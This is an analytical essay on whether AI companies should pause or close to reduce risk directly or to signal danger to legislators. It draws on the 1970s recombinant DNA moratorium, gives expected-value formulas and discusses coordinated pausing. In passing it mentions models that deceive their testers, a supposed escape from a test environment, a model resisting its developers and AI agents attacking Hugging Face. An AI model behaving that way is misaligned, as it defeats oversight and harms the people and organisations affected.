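Biologists in the 1970s halted experiments and explained the specific hazard. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

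In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria that could copy it. Berg had already postponed his own experiment with a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents.

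The letter described how the harm could happen, but its signatories acknowledged that the risk was potential and that they had little experimental data. Their success is therefore better evidence for being specific about a danger than for waiting for proof of it.

The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and consider guidelines. The NIH set up the committee that October. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They recommended that most of the work resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. They also recommended that scientists keep postponing the most dangerous experiments.

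The NIH issued guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter, and made its grants conditional on following them. It began to relax them a few years later, when the danger looked smaller than scientists had feared. Congress considered several bills but did not pass a general law. The connection between the halt and the government's response is much clearer than in the AI cases of 2026, because the signatories asked for a committee and guidelines and the NIH provided both.

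However, the biologists had several advantages over an AI developer:

- They stopped together. The signatories came from competing laboratories and asked everyone else to stop too, so a scientist who complied did not expect to be overtaken.
- They had less to lose. A delay could cost them credit for a discovery, but few had a product to sell or investors to satisfy. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, opened in 1976.
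- The NIH paid for much of the research and could withdraw the money. No government agency has that hold over frontier developers, which raise their money from investors and customers.
- They could postpone a few kinds of experiment and continue with the rest. AI developers are worried about general abilities that are difficult to separate from the useful ones.

The biologists also had a practical way to resume work. In Kwa's sequence, Anthropic stops because it has run out of precautions to try, so the halt could last for years and cost far more. The NIH case shows that a specific warning and a joint halt can quickly lead to rules when a friendly funder can impose them, but not that one company could get the same result from Congress.

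### Evidence without sacrifice

The legislator in the earlier example raised her estimate of the chance that AI is dangerous from 20 to about 30 per cent after a halt. Suppose the company also shows her a model trying to escape from its test environment. If outside experts have confirmed the demonstration, she thinks it is six times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. If she has only the company's word for it, she suspects that the company staged it and thinks it only twice as likely. A halt makes her less suspicious, so she raises the ratio for the unconfirmed demonstration from two to four.

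| What the legislator sees | Her estimate that the danger is real |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| A halt | 30% |
| The company's own demonstration | 33% |
| The company's own demonstration and a halt | 63% |
| A demonstration that outsiders have confirmed | 60% |
| A demonstration that outsiders have confirmed, and a halt | 72% |

The ratios are invented, but they illustrate how the effect of a sacrifice can depend on the evidence that comes with it. The halt adds 30 points when nobody else can vouch for the demonstration, but only 12 when outsiders have confirmed it. A developer that lets independent experts repeat its tests may therefore persuade people almost as well, at much lower cost, as one that also gives up its business.

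In June 2026, Anthropic offered evidence without making a sacrifice when it published *When AI builds itself*, which included internal data on how much AI was speeding up its own research. Commentary in Santa Cruz Works' *AI Brake Check* called publishing such data just before a stock market listing "the most expensive-looking trust signal money can buy", but argued that Anthropic had given up nothing because the pause it called for depended on global coordination. An analysis published by Fudan University similarly described the proposal as part of a long effort to build a safety narrative that strengthened the company's market position. According to the forum post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, many readers saw it as lip service.

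Others saw zeal rather than strategy. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) granted that the arguments seemed more rational than those in the 2023 open letter, but treated them as the same old doomerism and noted that humans were still around. Evidently, a company that publishes data but gives nothing up can be suspected of either motive. Anthropic's figures mostly concerned the speed of progress, however, and footage of a model resisting its developers might have been harder to dismiss.

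Some prominent sceptics say they would respond to proof of danger. Jensen Huang, who regards the current fears as a distraction, said "we have to shut the labs down" if the models prove unsafe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. A bigger sacrifice by Anthropic would not meet that condition, but a convincing demonstration might, depending largely on what Huang would accept as proof.

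### Proof may come too late

A developer that waits for decisive evidence may never get it. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people will "be able to trick us successfully", as Tom's Hardware reports. If so, safety tests will become less informative just as the models become more dangerous. In Kwa's sequence, Anthropic faces the same difficulty when it gets several inconclusive results and has to decide whether the model is safe or has learned to look safe.

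Suppose a company's halt today, without strong evidence of danger, would raise the chance of a binding law by 5 percentage points, while a halt backed by decisive evidence would raise it by 30. The company can halt only once, and if it waits for evidence that doesn't arrive in time, it gains nothing. Waiting is then better only if the chance of finding the evidence in time is greater than one in six. A company that expects its models to learn to deceive their testers should be less willing to wait than one that trusts its tests.

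The leading reply accepted that everyone dies if the threat is real and nobody can find conclusive evidence of it. It still favoured looking for that evidence over giving a warning that nobody believes.

A company may also be able to stop training first and then keep looking for evidence of danger in the models it already has. Kwa thought safety research at a paused Anthropic would basically collapse because it could no longer afford the computing power. Ruby replied that running existing models probably costs much less than a large training run, and guessed that the company might have 6 to 12 months at most. That could be long enough to find convincing evidence, unless the danger would only have appeared in the next model, which the company had decided not to train.

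### Publication can help others build the system

The evidence that would best convince a legislator may also be useful to a competitor or an attacker. In the leading reply, the writer admitted that Anthropic would find it tricky to publish its reasons without helping others increase the thing that had frightened it. For a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the clearest proof of danger would be working attacks on real software. If a developer announces that a model has a new ability, rivals learn that the ability is possible and worth pursuing, even without technical details.

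Publishing evidence can therefore strengthen the signalling effect of a halt while weakening its direct effect. Suppose a halt would delay a capability by two months, but a detailed report would help a less careful rival reach it two months sooner. The report would cancel the delay, and only its influence on governments and other developers could justify publishing it. Berg and his colleagues had less reason to worry about this, because journals had already published the basic techniques.

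A developer can limit the damage by showing the details to very few people. The UK AI Security Institute could repeat the tests and announce its conclusion without explaining how to reproduce the model. The public would then have to trust the institute instead of the developer. Briefing rivals is riskier, because one of them might use what it learned to catch up. The developer could tell them which safety techniques had failed without explaining how it had made the model so capable, and they could try the same techniques on their own models.

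## How should an action be judged when both justifications are offered?

A costly safety action can backfire both as direct risk reduction and as a signal. If a careful company closes, a careless one may take over its lead, and the announcement may convince people that talk of AI safety is a cover for failing businesses. The action should be judged on its total effect, including these harms, compared with the best thing the developer could have done instead.

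### A rule and an example

As before, *D* is the direct effect and *C* the cost, both measured as reductions in risk. The signalling effect depends on how outsiders take the message. Let *G* be the reduction in risk if the message moves policy, *L* the increase in risk if people misread it, and *p* the probability that it moves policy. The action is worthwhile when

*D* + *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*,

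which is the same as

*p* > (*C* + *L* − *D*) / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose a leading company is thinking of closing. Its exit would raise risk by 0.5 percentage points because a slightly less careful rival would take the lead, so *D* is −0.5. If the closure led to an effective law, risk would fall by 5 points. If people took it for bankruptcy or hysteria, risk would rise by 1 point, because they would be slower to believe the next warning. Leaving aside what the company gives up, the total effect is

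−0.5 + 5*p* − (1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 1.5,

which is positive when *p* is above 25 per cent. If the chance of success were 40 per cent, closing would reduce risk by 0.9 points. If it were 15 per cent, which is what one reader of Clymer's plan guessed for a closure by OpenAI, closing would raise risk by 0.6 points.

| Change to the example | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|
| No change | 25% |
| The direct effect is zero | 17% |
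| The direct effect is −4.8, as when a careful leader exits in the arrival-time model | 97% |
| Success removes only 2 points of risk | 50% |
| Success removes 10 points | 14% |
| Misreading does no harm | 10% |
| Misreading adds 3 points | 44% |
| The company could have removed 1 point by using its resources differently | 42% |

The table assumes that people either act on the message or misread it, but they might also ignore it. If half the failures did no harm, the break-even chance in the original example would fall to 18 per cent. Anyone using the rule should count the loss of a careful company only once, in either *D* or *C*.

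The rule leaves out the owners' losses, except where the money could have reduced risk. One commenter on Dickens's essay thought a closure might destroy a trillion dollars of value. If the catastrophe is human extinction, reducing the risk by one percentage point saves about 80 million lives on average. A trillion-dollar closure that did this would cost about $12,500 per life, far less than American regulators are willing to spend to prevent a death. The owners' losses are therefore a weak argument against a closure that would work, though they give us strong reason to expect that no company will try one.

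### Which inputs have evidence behind them?

The best evidence is about the direct effect of short delays, and even that comes from a model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In its model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

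The figure is so low because Anthropic has delayed a training run without stopping its research. Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If each month of delay removes 0.1 points of risk, two or three days remove 0.01 points at most. The direct case for the delay therefore depends almost entirely on the security and alignment work, which the estimate doesn't cover.

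Nobody has measured the other inputs. Research on product recalls and on how people judge messengers suggests that misreading is a serious possibility, but it doesn't give a probability for an AI company. Even less is known about how much harm misreading would do. *G* is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what kind of law passes. A law that removed 5 points of risk would be a remarkable success, whereas one that let a regulator intervene only when disaster was imminent might remove almost none.

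Someone who thinks *p* is somewhere between 10 and 50 per cent can't tell from the rule whether the company in the example should close, since the result ranges from 0.9 points of added risk to 1.5 points removed. But the rule does show which claims an advocate of closing has to defend. For instance, an advocate who argues that a law would be very valuable must also argue that the closure would make one likely.

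### Where the two aims conflict

Security work is usually best done quietly. A company that announces that its defences are not yet good enough gives thieves a reason to attack soon, but the admission also makes its delay look like a response to danger. Anthropic reduced this problem by publishing its essay after it had fixed thousands of faults, but this meant that outsiders heard about the original schedule only after the company had changed it.

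A company also has good reason to minimise what it loses from a delay. It can keep small experiments running, find other uses for idle chips and schedule the delay for when its next model wouldn't be ready anyway. But these measures weaken the signal, because an insincere company could accept the same delay.

The most visible sacrifice may not be the most useful one. Tech Trenches observes that headlines about Amodei's essay focused on the postponed training run, but Lifland expects more from Anthropic's promised 14-day wait. He estimates that keeping up the wait throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

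That promise has earned Anthropic little credit. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He calculates that the waits would add up to 84 days over six generations of models, assuming no progress happens during them. Lifland's lower figures may be more realistic, since researchers can keep working with older models while they wait. Even so, the 14-day wait may have several times the effect of a six-week delay, though it sounds less serious.

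#### Pausing or leaving for good

A permanent exit is stronger evidence of sincerity than a pause, but a pause lets the company correct a mistake. Suppose the company in the example could instead pause within its lead. The pause would reduce risk by 0.1 points directly and by another 1 point if it moved policy, but would increase risk by 0.2 points if people misread it. The expected reduction is 1.2*p* − 0.1 points, where *p* is the chance of moving policy, so pausing is worthwhile when *p* is above about 8 per cent. Closing is better than pausing only when *p* is above 29 per cent. An advocate of closing therefore has to show that it is better than pausing, not only better than carrying on as usual.

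This comparison gives both actions the same chance of success. If a closure would persuade people much more often than a pause, because nobody could call it a publicity stunt, closing would more easily be the better choice. However, a company that pauses can still close later.

### Can a company do this only once?

The forum post that proposed a verified three-month pause by Anthropic in June 2026 offered both justifications. Besides working on safety, the company would declare that there was now a significant risk of accidentally creating an uncontrollable AI, and ask other developers to stop and join the work. The writer expected OpenAI and Google DeepMind to feel pressure because their leaders had said things like "if the others stop, we would stop too".

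The writer cited Claude Mythos Preview as a precedent. After Anthropic restricted the model, Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office, called for a German AI safety institute, something the writer had not thought very likely before. The writer believed that Anthropic's decision to withhold the model had attracted as much attention as the model's hacking skills.

Critics doubted that a general pause would have the same effect. One pointed out that Anthropic had restricted Mythos over a specific danger that people could easily understand, and argued that pausing over vague concerns and then resuming without much progress would send a weaker signal. Another thought politicians would have dismissed the restriction as arrogance or hype if it had been the only signal, and gave more weight to the banks with large security budgets that had told the US Treasury the model was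 a big deal.

The main reply was that a company can do this only once and would be very unlikely to set off a global pause. A closure is final, but a three-month pause ends by itself and can be repeated. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September. A company can't repeat the surprise of its first announcement, however. If it resumes with no agreement and no better safety methods, officials may pay less attention the next time, and that loss should be counted in *L*.

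The critics also expected better odds of changing policy later, once more researchers were worried. Suppose that closing the company in the example has a 30 per cent chance of changing policy today and would have a 50 per cent chance next year. Closing would remove 0.3 points of risk if done now and 1.5 points if done next year, so waiting is better if there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the company will close next year. If today's chance of changing policy is 40 per cent, waiting is better only if the company is more than 60 per cent likely to close next year.

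Several of the conditions the critics were waiting for had been met by December. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, rival chief executives had endorsed a slower pace, and employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI had warned journalists about unreleased models. The critics could still have good reasons to wait, such as a new Congress in January, but they need to say what they are waiting for.

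Häggström rejects waiting altogether. He supports what participants in a late-2026 debate called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", a name that combines the two justifications. His moral principle is that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, without conditions. But a company like the one in the example would slightly raise the risk by stopping, unless its message got through. What the principle requires of the company is clear only if stopping would delay the disaster, or if the company's duty is to avoid being the one that causes it.

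### Promises that depend on other developers

A developer can avoid being overtaken by promising to stop only if its rivals stop too. Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's June 2026 version of this promise as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. Such a pledge is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, because the developer gives up almost nothing by making it. But it can still reassure rivals who would also stop if others did.

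A conditional statement can also reveal a company's real objection. Mowshowitz, taking up a request by Scott Alexander, wants Amodei either to say that an indefinite pause would be desirable if and only if it included all relevant parties, or to admit that he would oppose it even then. Amodei gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the danger from authoritarian states would disappear if everyone stopped. People often confuse joint pauses with unilateral ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks this habit with a character who answers every proposal for a joint pause by attacking a unilateral one.

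#### How coordinated pausing would work

The most detailed scheme of this kind comes from Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with similar models, and stops publishing related research.
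3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who can make a developer comply.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
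|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | The other developers, through financial penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Law | A regulator | The regulator |

They like the voluntary version least, and think a shared auditor comes close to the best balance between what is good for society and what developers might accept. A contract between competitors could break antitrust law. They expect separate agreements with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, to avoid this, though they say they are not antitrust experts.

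Coordination improves the direct effect because rivals no longer take over the work. Suppose the company in the closure example pauses instead, and the direct effect is −0.5 points if rivals continue but +0.5 if they join. If there is an even chance that they will join, the expected direct effect is zero, and the break-even chance of moving policy falls from 25 to 17 per cent. If they are certain to join, it falls to 8 per cent.

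When a contract or law forces a company to pause, outsiders learn almost nothing about whether its leaders are sincere, because cynical leaders would have had to pause as well. Outsiders learn instead that a model failed a test, which is evidence about the danger whatever anyone at the company believes. Any evidence of sincerity comes earlier, when a leading company agrees to rules that could make it lose its lead. A company that is behind gives up less by agreeing. Alaga and Schuett warn that if developers use different auditors, some of those behind might even want to trigger a pause to catch up.

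They don't say how dangerous a model must be to fail, and admit that setting this threshold is one of the hardest parts of the scheme. It is easier to agree on pausing when the threshold is left undefined. In an expert survey they cite, 93 per cent of 51 respondents thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but that wording leaves open what counts as sufficient.

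OpenAI began to address this question on the day of Amodei's November essay with *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Developers would track progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. OpenAI said its own September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and gave this as a reason for common standards. But Tech Trenches notes that the proposal contains no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body, so it doesn't yet commit OpenAI to stopping at any particular point.

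Verification may be easier than Anthropic suggested in June. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group argue that anyone cheating on a pause would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to build models far beyond current ones. They propose a worldwide halt to the production of chips that can train frontier models, while factories continue to make chips that can only run approved models. If this worked, the direct reduction in risk would no longer depend on anyone's promises, but it would require more international cooperation than a single company's pause could bring about.

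### Buying time and signalling to China

The AI Futures Project offers both justifications for a much larger pause. Lifland writes that it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible "in order to buy time and signal seriousness to China", then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, the project's preferred agreement, Plan A, would pause frontier development for a couple of years. The article describes the plan as thoughtful but a little like a fairy tale.

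Amodei, by contrast, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and aims Anthropic's delay at American legislators, not at Beijing.

This reflects a disagreement about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland reads him as believing that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, and replies that safety would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If Lifland is right, a delay of a few weeks or months does almost nothing to reduce risk directly, and matters mainly as a signal to China that could help bring about an agreement. If Amodei is right, a few months of careful work could be worthwhile even if China ignores it.

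A slowdown by the United States may reduce its lead by less than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't benefit from American work. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, buy specialised data after it becomes cheaper, and adopt methods that others have already proven. If American developers hold back their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from.

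This means the pause that Lifland wants would sacrifice less, but it also supports Amodei, because ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without necessarily needing an agreement with China. However, the article examines limits on computing power and delays to releases, not a complete stop. If American research stopped entirely, Chinese companies would eventually run out of things to copy but could still make progress of their own.

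Lifland's plan to end the pause if talks fail limits the damage from a failed signal. It also weakens the signal, since officials in Beijing who expect the Americans to give up within a few months might wait. But a pause that visibly reduces the United States' lead would be harder for Beijing to dismiss than Amodei's September proposal was. If only Anthropic paused, Beijing would learn little about what the American government would accept.

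### When does a gesture mislead?

An action taken mainly as a signal can still be honest. In Spence's example, employers can correctly identify productive workers by their education, even though it teaches them nothing useful. Similarly, a company that halts only to show that it is afraid is being honest if it is afraid. It misleads people if it lets them think the halt has made them safer when its leaders don't expect it to, or if it presents a six-week halt as a sacrifice when it would have needed that time anyway.

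The blogger at Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic described the same delay as a risk to investors before it went public and as safety leadership afterwards. The two descriptions are consistent, because a delay has to be bad for business to be a costly signal. The more serious problem is that Amodei gives both a direct reason and a signalling reason without saying how much each one mattered. A company could clear this up by applying the secrecy test publicly and saying whether it would have taken the same step if nobody had ever found out.

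A company that gives two reasons for a pause can also switch between them. If the pause doesn't lead to a law, the company can say that at least it fixed its security, and if the fixes turn out to be worthless, it can say that it showed it was serious. Suppose each justification has a 30 per cent chance of seeming to succeed through luck alone, and the two are independent. Then there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one will seem to succeed, even if the pause achieved nothing.

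Holding back the first version of Claude in 2022 didn't prevent a race, but according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, many people in the AI safety community came to see the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety before money. This new justification came from observers, and Amodei himself told TIME that the decision was "not totally clear-cut". The signal also mostly reached people who already shared his fears. By TIME's account, regulators became aware of the danger because of ChatGPT, the kind of product Amodei had hoped to delay.

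A developer can prevent such switching by stating beforehand what would count as success for each justification. It might say that a pause has reduced risk directly if outside testers can no longer steal a dummy copy of its weights, and has worked as a signal if a rival adopts the same delay within six months. If only the first condition is met, the developer can claim credit for better security but not for leadership.

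Written criteria are not enough if the company can quietly replace them. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety standards, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released a model under third-level protections without having fully defined ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic also said that its current policy defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4, but Obsolete found that the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests the company had originally promised. Anthropic showed the removal of the promise in a marked-up document linked from its website, but did not include it in the main summary of changes.

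There is a good case for letting companies revise their policies. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares commitments to act if a certain danger appears to early versions of software, which companies release unfinished and then improve. He thinks mature standards could take decades to develop, and that critics should look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. His argument supports changing the criteria for the next pause, but not for a pause the company has already announced. An outside evaluator with a dated copy of the criteria could point out any attempt to change them after the announcement.

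### Measuring the two effects afterwards

The direct effect and the signal need separate measures, because either could succeed while the other failed.

| Claim | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The halt delayed dangerous capabilities | When the leading models pass a fixed set of tests | Forecasts that outsiders recorded before the halt |
| Rivals did not take over the work | Rivals' hiring, use of chips and launch dates | Their plans and trends before the halt |
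| The repairs made the models safer | Faults and break-ins that outside testers find | Results of the same tests before the repairs |
| People understood the message | What legislators and their staff believe about the company and the danger | Beliefs of similar people who have not heard about the halt |
| The message changed decisions | New laws or pauses, and the reasons people give for them | Predictions that outsiders recorded before the halt |

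Some effects are too small to detect. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a delay of two or three days makes a difference of 1 to 2 per cent. No existing test could distinguish that from ordinary variation between models. Anthropic therefore could not show that its six-week delay had held back dangerous capabilities by the amount Lifland estimates, though it could show that outside testers now find it harder to steal its weights.

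A halt's effect on beliefs is easier to measure than its effect on policy. Researchers could describe a halt to a randomly chosen half of a group of legislative staff, then ask everyone how sincere the company is and how dangerous AI is. They could also ask those who read about the halt why they think the company stopped. The answers would show how many people attribute the halt to business failure, strategy or irrational fear, and so give the first real estimate of how often people misread such a message. To reliably detect a rise from 30 to 40 per cent in the share who think the company is sincere, researchers would need about 700 people, which is more than the number of members of Congress but far fewer than the number of their staff.
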